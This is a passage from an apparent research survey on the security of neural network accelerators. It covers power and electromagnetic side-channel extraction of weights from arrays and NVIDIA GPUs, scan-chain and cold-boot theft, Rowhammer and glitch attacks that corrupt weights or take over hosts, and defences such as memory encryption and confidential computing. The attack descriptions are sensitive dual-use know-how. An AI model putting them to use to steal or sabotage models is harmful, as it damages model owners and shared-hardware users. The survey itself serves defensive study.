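| Correlation | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.96 | |

For a weight of 3, the predicted flips average 2.5 and the power measurements average 25. The differences from those averages are −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −0.5 for the flips, and −1, −7, 14 and −6 for the power. Multiplying each flip difference by the matching power difference and adding the results gives 28. The squared differences add up to 3 for the flips and 282 for the power, so ρ = 28 / √(3 × 282) = 0.96. The attacker correctly picks 3. Real attacks need far more than four measurements because noise can easily reverse a gap like the one between 0.77 and 0.96. They also fail if the chip mixes secret random numbers into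 its totals, a defence called masking, because the attacker can no longer predict the totals.

The first weight in a sum is harder to recover than the later ones. If the register had started at 0, the predicted flips would have been 1, 1, 2 and 1 for weights of both 1 and 2, because doubling a binary number shifts its 1s left without changing how many there are. The predicted flips differ only when the chip adds the product to a nonzero total.

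### What happens when many units work at once

In *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis*, Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues (2021) attacked two small systolic arrays, which are grids of multiply-and-add units that pass data to their neighbours. They built both on an FPGA and modelled one on Google's first TPU. Each array had nine units and held nine secret 8-bit weights. The attacker knew the accelerator's design and the network's structure and could choose the inputs, but didn't need to see the outputs.

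The researchers recorded 20,000 traces from the first array and 50,000 from the TPU-like one. Ordinary CPA often gave half the correct value for the first weight in a sum, such as 11 instead of 22, and this error made the weights after it wrong too. So they kept several candidates for the first weight, continued the attack with each, and chose the series that correlated best at the end. This recovered all nine weights on the first array. On the TPU-like array, it recovered six and left two possibilities for each of the other three.

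Nine units is very few compared with the 65,536 in the first TPU, and each added unit makes the combined signal harder to separate. Suppose a second unit in the toy example has a weight of 1 and processes the same inputs at the same time, also starting from a total of 3. It flips 3, 2, 2 and 1 bits, so the two units together flip 5, 4, 6 and 3. Even with perfect measurements, those totals correlate at 0.77 with the predictions for a weight of 3, at 0.63 with those for 1, and at 0.89 with those for 2, so the best match is 2, a weight that neither unit holds. More varied inputs should fix this small case, but the problem grows with the number of units.

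In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (January 2026), Brosch, Probst and colleagues studied how the number of parallel units affects correlation power analysis (CPA). The units all multiply the same input by different weights, as in many accelerators when they compute the neurons of one layer. In noise-free simulations, CPA worked with up to about 15 units. With more, a wrong guess at a weight correlated better with the power consumption than the right one. On an FPGA, CPA failed with eight units even after 100,000 power traces. The researchers ran the FPGA at 1 MHz to keep the measurements clean, whereas Google's Edge TPU runs at 500 MHz.

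The nine units in the older experiment were still vulnerable because they processed different inputs at any given moment. Brosch and colleagues explain that the other units' power use is then independent of the target's, so an attacker can average it out by recording more traces. When all the units share an input, their power use rises and falls together, and averaging doesn't separate them.

These limits apply to an attacker who measures the whole chip. A small electromagnetic probe near the circuit picks up mainly the units closest to it, and Brosch and colleagues conclude that attacking highly parallel accelerators requires such local measurement. They note that the DPU study recovered weights only for filters with one input channel and one output channel.

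### Weights from commercial GPUs

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used local measurements to recover weights from the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two NVIDIA boards built for devices that run networks themselves, such as cameras and drones. GPUs are difficult targets because they run many threads (streams of instructions) at once, and the timing of those threads varies between runs. This makes the traces noisy and hard to align.

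The researchers first analysed NVIDIA's software to find out which partial sums it computes. They then ran a network with the same structure on an identical device, using their own weights, to learn where and when each weight affects the emissions. After that, they attacked the target.

Recording traces from the Jetson Nano, about 15 million according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, took ten days, and aligning them took another day or two. On the newer Orin Nano, with 8-bit integer weights, each step took one day. Computing each weight then took five or six minutes. At six minutes each, computing the 9.7 million weights of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network, one after another would take about 110 years, although an attacker could share the work among many computers.

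The attacker must know the network's structure, open the device, and measure it over many runs with known inputs. For 8-bit weights, the attacker must also choose the inputs. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

The experiment was also easier than a real theft would be. Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the BarraCUDA researchers, explain that the network had random weights, not trained ones. The analysis of each weight used the true values of the weights before it, so one mistake could not cause others. A thief would have to rely on the recovered values, including any wrong ones.

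*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer traces. It attacked the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano, the GPU's dedicated units for multiplying matrices. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. The BarraCUDA attack predicted the power use of a single thread and treated the others as noise. The newer attack adds up the predictions for all the threads in a group that use the weight, which turns much of that noise into signal. Parallelism helps the attacker here because the units share a weight, whereas the units in the arrays that Brosch and colleagues studied shared an input.

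The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. That layer had 32 filters of nine weights each. The researchers did not attack the second layer. They chose the inputs so that only one unknown weight at a time affected each result. An attacker who could not choose the inputs would have to guess four 8-bit weights together, or about 4.3 billion combinations, and would probably need more traces.

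The number of traces the attack needs is less clear. Horvath and colleagues report averages of 300,000 and 100,000 in consecutive sentences, apparently for the same method, and do not explain the difference. The higher figure is safer to use, and both are far below the millions of traces used in BarraCUDA. The researchers also combined measurements from several moments that involve the same weight. In one example, they identified the weight from three such measurements after little more than 10,000 traces, but this was a single favourable case.

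The same paper also reports an exploratory experiment on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The researchers placed an antenna 100 cm away, behind glass, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They assumed that the attacker knew seven of the eight weights that contributed to a result and had to find only the eighth, out of 5,106 candidates. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first for one of the model's weight matrices, fifth for another and twelfth for a third.

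Information about weights can reach an antenna a metre away, but nobody has stolen a language model this way. Horvath and colleagues say exploiting the leak is not yet practical. The attack on the Jetson board also required the attacker to set the input numbers freely, which isn't possible with a language model because it converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication.

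### Why deep networks are hard to copy

Qaiss and colleagues tested how well CPA could work with noise-free measurements. They simulated an attacker who knows the network's structure and sees the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum. For comparison, they simulated the same attack on the cipher AES.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
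| AES | 1 (first round) | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 | exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 | copy as accurate as the original |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 | copy as accurate as the original |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | 200,000 | incomplete |

A network's depth affects recovery much more than its size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ten times as many traces were not enough for ResNet-18, which is deeper. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, while the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The attempt on ResNet-18 failed in the second-to-last layer, after computation that would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

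The copies in the table are approximate. An exact copy is harder to obtain, and even 150,000 perfect traces did not reveal every weight of the eight-layer network.

Rounding is one reason a weight may not be recoverable exactly. The simulated networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced further apart as they get larger. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8 and the input is 1, weights of 0.001 and 0.002 both leave the total at 8, so an attacker can't distinguish them by measuring that total. Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision.

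Researchers compared each true weight with the nearest possible wrong value. Rounding in the multiplication alone gives both values the same product for about a quarter of inputs. At the second weight in a sum, the totals match for about half of inputs, and late in a long sum the rate approaches 100%, because the totals tend to grow and rounding a larger total removes small differences. An attacker can tell the two values apart only with inputs that produce different totals. Ciphers don't have this property, because their designers make sure that a small change in the key changes the result thoroughly.

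CPA needs inputs that differ between traces, but the data also become less varied in deeper layers. A network that sorts images into ten classes gradually discards the differences between images of the same class, and ReLU removes more of them by setting negative numbers to 0. If a weight's input is always 0, the weight never changes the total, so no number of traces will reveal it.

Qaiss and colleagues found two ways to increase the variety in a weight's inputs. The first is to feed the network realistic images instead of random pixels. The second is to analyse the place in the image where the weight's inputs vary most, which is possible because a convolution layer applies the same weight at many places. Without the second, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

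Tests on networks with random weights are a poor guide to how well an attack can recover a trained network's weights. When the researchers gave their eight-layer network random weights, its values either overflowed or shrank towards zero in the deeper layers, and the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. The attack got much further with the trained weights.

Noise sharply increases the number of traces the attack needs. With random noise whose standard deviation equalled four bit flips, the attack on the eight-layer network needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At eight bit flips it needed about 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 were not enough.

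The researchers estimated a realistic noise level by simulating the BarraCUDA experiment and adjusting the noise until their results matched the published ones. This gave a standard deviation of 850, more than 50 times the largest possible signal, since a 16-bit total can flip at most 16 bits. They then attacked a trained network, EfficientNet-B0, and let errors carry over from one weight to the next. With 12.24 million traces, the attack found the exact value of 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74% of those in the second. Recovering the whole first layer would therefore take well over ten million traces.

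That estimate comes from one set of measurements on one kind of GPU, and Kraken shows that better predictions can extract more signal from each trace. Qaiss and colleagues left integer networks for later work and think they may be easier to attack. Many small accelerators use 8-bit integers, as did the network in Kraken. Integers avoid the rounding problem, but they don't make the data in deep layers more varied, and the Kraken attack stopped at the first layer.

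The prospects are worse for large language models. Qaiss and colleagues think their techniques are unlikely to scale to models like GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and has 96 layers. They expect that recovering a full model in practice will require new methods, because cleaner measurements and more traces are unlikely to be enough.

### What an imperfect copy is worth

A copied network can work as well as the original even if many of its weights are slightly wrong, unlike a cipher key, which is useless if one bit is wrong. Potluri and Koushanfar therefore distinguish attackers who want the exact weights from those who want a copy that behaves similarly. Some attackers in the second group only need the copy to be accurate on ordinary data, while others need it to match the original on any input.

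The copy made from 5,000 traces of the eight-layer network reached about the same accuracy as the original, 84.45%, even though some of its weights were wrong. Many errors disappear during the computation. If the correct total is −2 and the faulty one is −3, ReLU turns both into 0. Rounding removes other errors. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals matched the original ones again within a few additions.

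Some larger errors are easy to repair. If none of a neuron's inputs is negative, reversing the signs of all its weights hardly changes the correlation, so the attack may return them with the wrong signs. In the last layer, this error makes the copy consistently misjudge one class. An attacker with a few labelled images can notice the pattern and reverse the signs.

An approximate copy can also help an attacker make adversarial examples for the original network, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that causes the network to make a mistake. Attackers find such changes most easily when they have the exact weights. Examples made with the 5,000-trace copy caused mistakes in the original about as often as examples made with its true weights, and more often than those made with a substitute network that the researchers had trained.

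An attacker who recovers only the first few layers can still use them. The attacker can tell where the attack begins to fail in deeper layers, because the best guess no longer stands out from the others, and can then keep the layers before that point and train new ones to follow them. In experiments by Qaiss and colleagues, starting with more recovered layers substantially reduced the training data needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy. It also made adversarial examples more effective against the original. This approach still requires suitable training data, and the researchers tested it with layers from noise-free attacks.

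A thief may also need only a small part of a model if the rest is public. Many developers adapt an open model with LoRA, a training method that changes only a small subset of the weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker who has identified the public model has to recover only that subset, but they have not demonstrated such a theft.

### Reading the weights through test circuitry or memory

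A scan chain, a common test circuit, lets an engineer stop the chip, link its registers into a line and shift their contents out bit by bit. Someone who can do this while a network is running can read intermediate results directly, without having to average out noise.

Potluri and Aysu, in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, worked out how to obtain weights in this way. Their attacker sees only each neuron's output after ReLU. If the output is above 0, a small change in one input changes it in proportion to that input's weight:

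weight = change in output / change in input

The neuron with weights 2, −1 and 3 gives 6 for the inputs 4, 5 and 1. If the last input rises from 1 to 2, the output rises to 9. The last input's weight is therefore (9 − 6) / (2 − 1) = 3. Once the attacker has all the weights, they can find the neuron's bias by subtracting the weighted inputs from the output.

The method gives no information while ReLU holds the output at 0, so the attacker must first find inputs that keep the neuron active. Deeper layers require more work because changing one input to the network usually changes many inputs to a deep neuron. Potluri and Aysu use the weights already recovered to calculate an input that activates just one neuron in the previous layer, which isolates a single connection. Negative weights sometimes require a second active neuron to keep the output above 0.

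In simulations of six small, fully connected networks, the attack recovered the parameters almost exactly. The largest network had 100,480 parameters and required about 43,000 queries, with a maximum error of 2⁻⁴⁹. The networks used 64-bit floating-point numbers, which are much more precise than those on most accelerators. Potluri and Aysu did not try the attack on a physical chip, and its accuracy on a convolutional or 8-bit network has not been shown.

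The attacker needs access to a test port that the manufacturer has not disabled, knowledge of the network's structure, and a map of where each register appears in the chain. Making that map may require reverse engineering the chip. Potluri and Aysu envision the attacker as a company that tests chips for other firms. The network must already be on the chip during the test, so testing a blank accelerator at the factory would reveal nothing about a model that its owner loads later.

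A cold-boot attack copies the weights from memory. Memory chips normally lose their contents soon after the power goes off, but much more slowly when very cold. An attacker with physical access to a running device cools its memory, restarts the device with other software and copies what remains.

Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *DeepFreeze*, used this attack to take the weights from the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The Raspberry Pi was the host for Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator, which they did not have to attack. The host had password protection and encrypted storage, and the model file was encrypted too, but the attack still worked because Intel's software has to decrypt the model on the host before sending it to the accelerator.

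The researchers recovered the structure of all six networks they tested, and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%. The attacker doesn't need to know the structure in advance, because the software keeps a text description of it in the same memory as the weights, and the text's fixed format makes errors easy to correct. A few damaged weights took impossible values, and the researchers brought these back into the normal range. The copies lost at most 0.5% of their accuracy.

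Won and colleagues estimate that the attack costs less than $10, compared with $1,000 to $100,000 for the side-channel attacks they reviewed. The attack also does not have to work through the network layer by layer, so depth is less of an obstacle than it is for CPA.

The result depends on how well the memory keeps its contents. At the higher error rates of earlier cold-boot experiments, the copied networks lost up to 70% of their accuracy. Repeating the attack helps little because errors tend to affect the same bits each time, but retraining the damaged copy, without the original training data, reduced the loss to less than 10%.

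They reported the problem to Intel in March 2021. Intel recommended a secure enclave, a part of the host's processor that keeps data safe from the rest of the system, but cheap hosts do not always have one.

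## Can an honestly built accelerator be made to give wrong answers?

An accelerator that matches its design exactly can still compute wrong answers if someone disturbs it while it runs, which is called fault injection. This can change the weights in memory, where an error stays until something overwrites it, or briefly disrupt the arithmetic inside the chip. In both cases, the damage depends heavily on which bit changes.

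### Why one flipped bit can matter more than a hundred

A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Apart from a few special cases, its value is:

value = ± (1 + fraction / 1024) × 2^(exponent − 15)

A weight of 0.75 has a fraction of 512 and an exponent of 14, because 1.5 × 2⁻¹ = 0.75. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the first bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 1.5 × 2¹⁵ = 49,152. If the lowest bit of the fraction flips instead, the fraction becomes 513 and the weight only rises to about 0.7505.

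Flipping a bit can't change an 8-bit integer nearly as much. With a step of 0.01, the chip stores 0.75 as 75. The top bit of a signed 8-bit integer counts for −128, so flipping it gives 75 − 128 = −53.

| Number format | Bit that flips | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | lowest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.7505 |
| 16-bit floating point | top exponent bit | 0.75 | 49,152 |
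| 8-bit integer | lowest bit | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 8-bit integer | top bit | 0.75 | −0.53 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes most weights in a typical trained network, so flipping that bit usually makes the weight enormous. A weight of 49,152, for example, far outweighs everything else its neuron adds up, and the next layer passes the error on to many other neurons.

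Most random errors are harmless by comparison. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit image network, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. As in an imperfect copy of a network, small errors partly cancel or disappear before they reach the output, and the answer changes only if a different class ends up with the highest score. An attacker who wants to ruin a quantized network with a few flips therefore has to choose which bits to flip.

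### Choosing which bits to flip

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row repeatedly makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. An attacker can cause this effect, called Rowhammer, from an ordinary program without permission to write to the victim's data. Someone with physical access can also flip memory bits with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse.

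The attacker can find the most damaging bits using gradients, which are also used to train networks. The gradient of a weight measures how much the network's error would change if the weight changed slightly. A search algorithm ranks the bits by gradient, tries the most promising flip, recalculates and repeats. Lee and colleagues describe such a search that needed only 10 to 20 flips to reduce a quantized network's accuracy to chance.

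Yao and colleagues showed that Rowhammer could produce such flips on a real machine. Only some cells in a memory chip are weak enough to flip, and each tends to flip in one direction, so they first mapped the weak cells and then searched only for flips that those cells allowed. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, between 2 and 24 flips were enough to reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing. The accuracy of VGG-16, trained to sort images into ten classes, fell from 93.24% to 10.82% after 13 flips, which took 66 seconds. A different set of 20 flips took 96 seconds. Extra flips outside the chosen set made the damage smaller.

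The same approach can push a network towards a particular wrong answer. With 18 flips, the researchers made a smaller network assign 99.63% of all test images to a class they had picked.

These attackers had to know every weight, which is easy if the victim uses a public model but hard if the model is private and the weights must be recovered through side channels. They also had to run a program on the victim's computer, a desktop that ran the network on its processor and used DDR3, an old type of memory. That memory was very vulnerable, with about 600,000 weak cells. When the researchers limited the attack to one in a thousand of those cells, it missed its goal on two of four networks.

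Lee and colleagues describe another attack for which the attacker needs the full model. It targets networks that store only their nonzero weights, along with a record of where each one belongs. Flipping bits in the record changes the network's connections without altering any weight. After 30 flips, an object detector reported a chair in a picture of a person and a horse.

### Rowhammer on GPU memory

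For a decade, Rowhammer research dealt mainly with the memory of ordinary processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. This workstation card, which cloud companies also rent out, uses GDDR6 memory. The researchers spent 30 hours on each of four memory banks and found eight flips in total.

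The researchers tested four of the bit flips on five image-classification networks with 16-bit floating-point weights. Before the flips, the networks' accuracy ranged from 57% to 80%. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and either one could reduce accuracy to 0.1% or less. Guessing among the networks' 1,000 classes would achieve 0.1%. The other two flips hit fraction bits and reduced accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

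The attack doesn't require knowledge of the weights. The researchers shifted the victim's data by a random distance before each attempt, so that the weak cell held a different weight, and reported the worst damage in 50 attempts. For one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to cut the networks' accuracy by more than 99% on average. However, the attacker must take turns with the victim on one GPU, and the victim's software must reuse freed memory in a predictable way. The attack did not seriously damage networks with 32-bit weights, because none of the flips fell on their top exponent bit.

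The A6000 also had its error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data so the memory system can repair a flipped bit. In July 2025, NVIDIA responded by advising customers to switch ECC on across several generations of workstation and datacentre products (TechSpot, *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*). ECC slows neural networks on the A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the card's memory, according to the researchers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

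In 2026, two teams presented attacks that go beyond spoiling a model's accuracy. GDDRHammer and GeForge flip bits in GPU memory to take over the host computer. Tom's Hardware reported that most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs tested were vulnerable. Both attacks corrupt page tables, the records that determine which memory a program may use. They work only if the host's IOMMU, which limits the parts of host memory a device can reach, is off. According to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings.

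*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a similar attack that gives an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory. An attacker with this access can read a neural network's weights and overwrite any of them, so they no longer depend on weak cells being in the right places and don't need to know the model beforehand.

ECC stopped all of these attacks, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to cause far more flips. They compared the number with those from earlier attacks on the same type of card:

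| Attack | Flips per GB on the RTX A6000, ECC off | Demonstrated effect | Worked with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | loss of accuracy | no |
| GeForge | 18 | control of the host | no |
| GPUBreach | 45 | control of the host | no |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | control of the host | no |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | crashes, control of the host | yes |

The other three cards also had many bit flips: about 73,000 per GB on the RTX A4000, 75,000 on the A4500 and 378,000 on the A5000.

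More flips defeat ECC because several can fall in the same small block of data. The A6000 appears to protect each 16 bytes with one byte of check bits. In a code of this type, any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. A single flip leaves the data one bit away from the correct pattern, so the card can repair it. After two flips, the data may be equally far from several valid patterns, so the card can detect the error but not correct it. Three flips can leave the data one bit away from a valid but wrong pattern. The card then flips a fourth bit to match that pattern and reports an ordinary corrected error.

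With ECC on, hammering four banks of the A6000 for about a day each caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, or roughly one an hour. Each of these stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. Only one error went undetected. An attacker could still use either kind to take control of the host, since the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. The takeover took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

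Silent errors, at one in four days, are too rare to be a good way of corrupting a particular weight, and the researchers did not measure any network's accuracy with ECC on. Their takeover also assumed that the attacker was the GPU's only user. For a model's owner, the realistic dangers with ECC on are repeated crashes and an intruder who controls the whole machine. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000 because they rented the others.

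NVIDIA issued a new notice in August 2026. According to a bulletin from OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, the notice recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares a GPU. ECC alone does not protect completely, and a driver update can't fully fix a weakness in the hardware.

No team has reported bit flips in the HBM of datacentre GPUs like the A100. But Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite tests in which researchers with special equipment flipped bits in an older generation, HBM2, after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. The A100's memory may resist the patterns tried so far, or its built-in error correction may hide single flips.

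### Glitches in the clock and the power supply

An attacker can also disturb the calculation instead of the memory. In each clock cycle, signals travel through the chip's logic gates, and registers store the results when the next clock pulse arrives. If a pulse comes too early, a register can store a result that isn't ready. A brief drop in voltage has the same effect because it slows the gates.

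Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which glitching 0.1% of clock cycles significantly reduced the accuracy of a network on an FPGA accelerator. The attacker knew nothing about the model. Glitches at this rate can overcome a network's robustness to random errors because they are so frequent. A chip running at 100 MHz would have 100,000 glitches a second, and each could disturb many units working in parallel. A glitch can also corrupt the high bits of a partial sum, which is a much larger error than a small change to one weight.

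Clock glitches normally require physical access to the device, but on an FPGA that several customers share, an attacker can cause voltage glitches remotely. The customers' circuits occupy separate areas of the chip but draw power from the same supply, so if one customer's circuit suddenly draws a large current, the voltage drops for the others too. Lee and colleagues report that researchers used this effect against a neural network accelerator and caused both random errors and duplicated results. Separating the customers' data doesn't prevent the attack, since the attacking circuit never touches the victim's data.

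Faults can also help an attacker steal a model. If the attacker knows the network's structure and can see its results, comparing correct results with faulty ones can reveal weights.

Voltage glitches also work on much larger chips than those in most of this research. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, used them on a cryptocurrency-mining card built around the same die as NVIDIA's A100. The glitches let Kate change the chip's fuses, which permanently record its settings, and so unlock memory and processing units that NVIDIA had disabled. Kate owned the card and was not trying to corrupt a network, but the result shows that someone with physical access to a datacentre-class chip can get past protections in its hardware.

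### How these attacks compare with trojans

A trojan is usually more predictable than a fault. Its designer decides what it does, and it can do the same thing on every altered chip. A Rowhammer attacker has to use whatever weak cells a particular card has. Lin and colleagues ran the older GPUHammer attack on four cards and got 658 flips on the A5000 but only 19 on the A4500. Most fault attacks also spoil the network's answers to all inputs, which its owner will probably notice, whereas a trojan can stay inactive until its trigger appears. Lee and colleagues mention a fault attack that affects only certain inputs, but the attacker must know the full model.

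Fault attacks require much less preparation in the supply chain than trojans do, because the weakness is already in the hardware. A Rowhammer attacker may need only permission to run programs on a vulnerable GPU. Someone planting a trojan must get access to the design or the factory before the chip is finished, perhaps years before the attack, but may then need only to supply an input.

A flipped weight affects every later answer until the owner reloads the model. Yao and colleagues note that flips generally disappear after a memory reset or a reboot, and accelerators used for training often recover by themselves because they keep updating the weights. But the weak cell remains, so an attacker who still has access can flip it again. Most glitches affect only the calculation in progress. A trojan in an ASIC lasts as long as the chip.

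A Rowhammer attack can leave evidence while it is happening. An administrator may see a rise in corrected memory errors or a series of crashes, and comparing the weights in memory with a clean copy would expose a changed one. But on the cards that Lin and colleagues tested, the counter for corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a reboot can erase the changed weight. A clock glitch may leave no record. Checking the weights doesn't reveal a trojan, but its circuitry remains in the chip, where an inspector could find it. An inspector who does may still be unable to tell which of the many companies that handled the design put it there.

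## How can a deployed accelerator be protected against reading and tampering?

An accelerator's owner can encrypt the data outside the chip, make the chip's power use and emissions less informative, or block access to the circuit itself. Each defence makes the chip slower, larger or less energy-efficient, and still leaves some attacks possible.

### Encrypting the memory and checking it

A chip with memory encryption scrambles each block of data with a secret key before writing it to external memory, and unscrambles it when reading it back. The key stays in a register on the chip, so an attacker who freezes the external memory and copies it gets only scrambled data.

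Encryption doesn't prevent tampering. An attacker who flips a bit in an encrypted weight can't control what it decrypts to, but the decrypted weight will still be wrong. The chip also stores a cryptographic hash of each block of data, a short value that changes if the data change. When it reads the block back, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. This detects flipped bits, including those caused by Rowhammer.

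An attacker could still save an old block with its old hash and put both back later, which is called a replay attack. To prevent this, the chip includes in each hash a count of how many times it has written to that address. If the count is now 3, a block hashed with a count of 2 fails the check.

Keeping track of these counts slows ordinary processors considerably. Lee and colleagues explain that accelerators avoid most of this slowdown because they read and write on a fixed schedule. They still have to encrypt and hash everything, and they must read a whole block to check any part of it. If one layer writes its output in blocks one value high and three wide, and the next layer needs a two-by-two square, the chip has to read two blocks, or six values, to get four. In one study, choosing better block shapes improved performance by up to 33%. Faster memory also needs more encryption circuits,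 which take up chip area and use energy.

Some designers save effort by encrypting only the most important weights, or by secretly reordering the rows and columns of the weight tables. A thief then can't easily assemble a working copy of the model. But reordering doesn't protect the user's inputs or the integrity of the weights, and neither method has a security proof.

Even full encryption leaves the addresses and timing of memory accesses visible, and attackers can infer a network's structure from them. Oblivious RAM makes the visible pattern of accesses independent of the real one, but it adds long delays and a lot of extra traffic. Defences with less overhead only mislead the observer. The chip can mix up its accesses at the boundaries between layers, split a layer into several, or send dummy requests. For example, a layer that writes 576 bytes could also write 200 meaningless bytes,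 so that an observer infers the wrong output size. Lee and colleagues report that attackers misled in this way built copies that performed worse than the original, but these defences have not been proven secure.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Cloud customers usually want protection from the cloud operator as well as from outsiders, and confidential computing is meant to provide it. The server's processor runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key the operator doesn't have. NVIDIA extended this protection to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation.

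The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt everything they send each other over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the encryption uses a number that changes with every message, so identical messages look different once encrypted. Each message also carries a tag that exposes any change to it. Both ends count the messages, so they can detect a replayed one.

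Before sending any data, the customer can request attestation, a signed report of which hardware and software is running. The GPU signs its report with a secret key that the manufacturer burned into the chip.

The data are not encrypted everywhere. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the H100 needs code and data in readable form in its HBM, the memory stacked inside the GPU's package. HBM on Blackwell is probably unencrypted too, though sources disagree. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Blackwell encrypts HBM, but they had no Blackwell GPU to test. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as readable in HBM on both generations, because encrypting every access would slow the GPU too much. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) mention encrypted memory for a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, but not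 for the B200, which uses HBM.

Confidential computing now causes little loss of speed if the software is suited to it. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4% to 8% on an H100 running a small language model. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% on well-configured B200s, 30% to 40% with standard software, and 10% to 13% when training on eight GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, and did not test security.

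Most of the avoidable loss came from sending commands to the GPU one by one, because encryption added about 12 microseconds to each. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, encryption increased the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the researchers bundled the commands, encryption increased it only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. The GPU's arithmetic ran at almost full speed throughout.

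### Devices on encrypted memory buses

A confidential GPU depends on the processor's confidential virtual machine, and the processor keeps the virtual machine's encrypted data in ordinary memory modules. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access can defeat this encryption using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed one such device, Battering RAM. According to KU Leuven, it cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. It manipulates the signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells. An attacker can then reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. A datacentre maintenance worker could do this without leaving a trace.

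In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) only read the memory traffic. Their device cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. It was the first to work on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory.

The researchers exploited the processors' deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. If a memory location holds 0, then 7, then 0 again, an observer without the encryption key can still see that the first and third values match. When a processor signs a message, the secret signing key determines which entries it looks up in a table. By matching encrypted values, the researchers worked out which entries the processor had used, and from those the signing key.

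They extracted an Intel processor's attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could use the key to sign false reports for software running without any protection. They could also present the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. Customers would have seen a valid attestation while their GPU work ran unprotected.

The attack works without breaking the GPU's own encryption or reading its HBM, because a customer who trusts a false report will send the model to the attacker. It requires physical access and control of the server's operating system, but a dishonest operator has both.

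The companies disagree about whether confidential computing should withstand such attacks. NVIDIA's white paper lists protection against interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among its goals. Intel (2025) responded to the earlier attacks by saying that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or replay. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the DDR5 attack. AMD confirmed the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but plans no fix, because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

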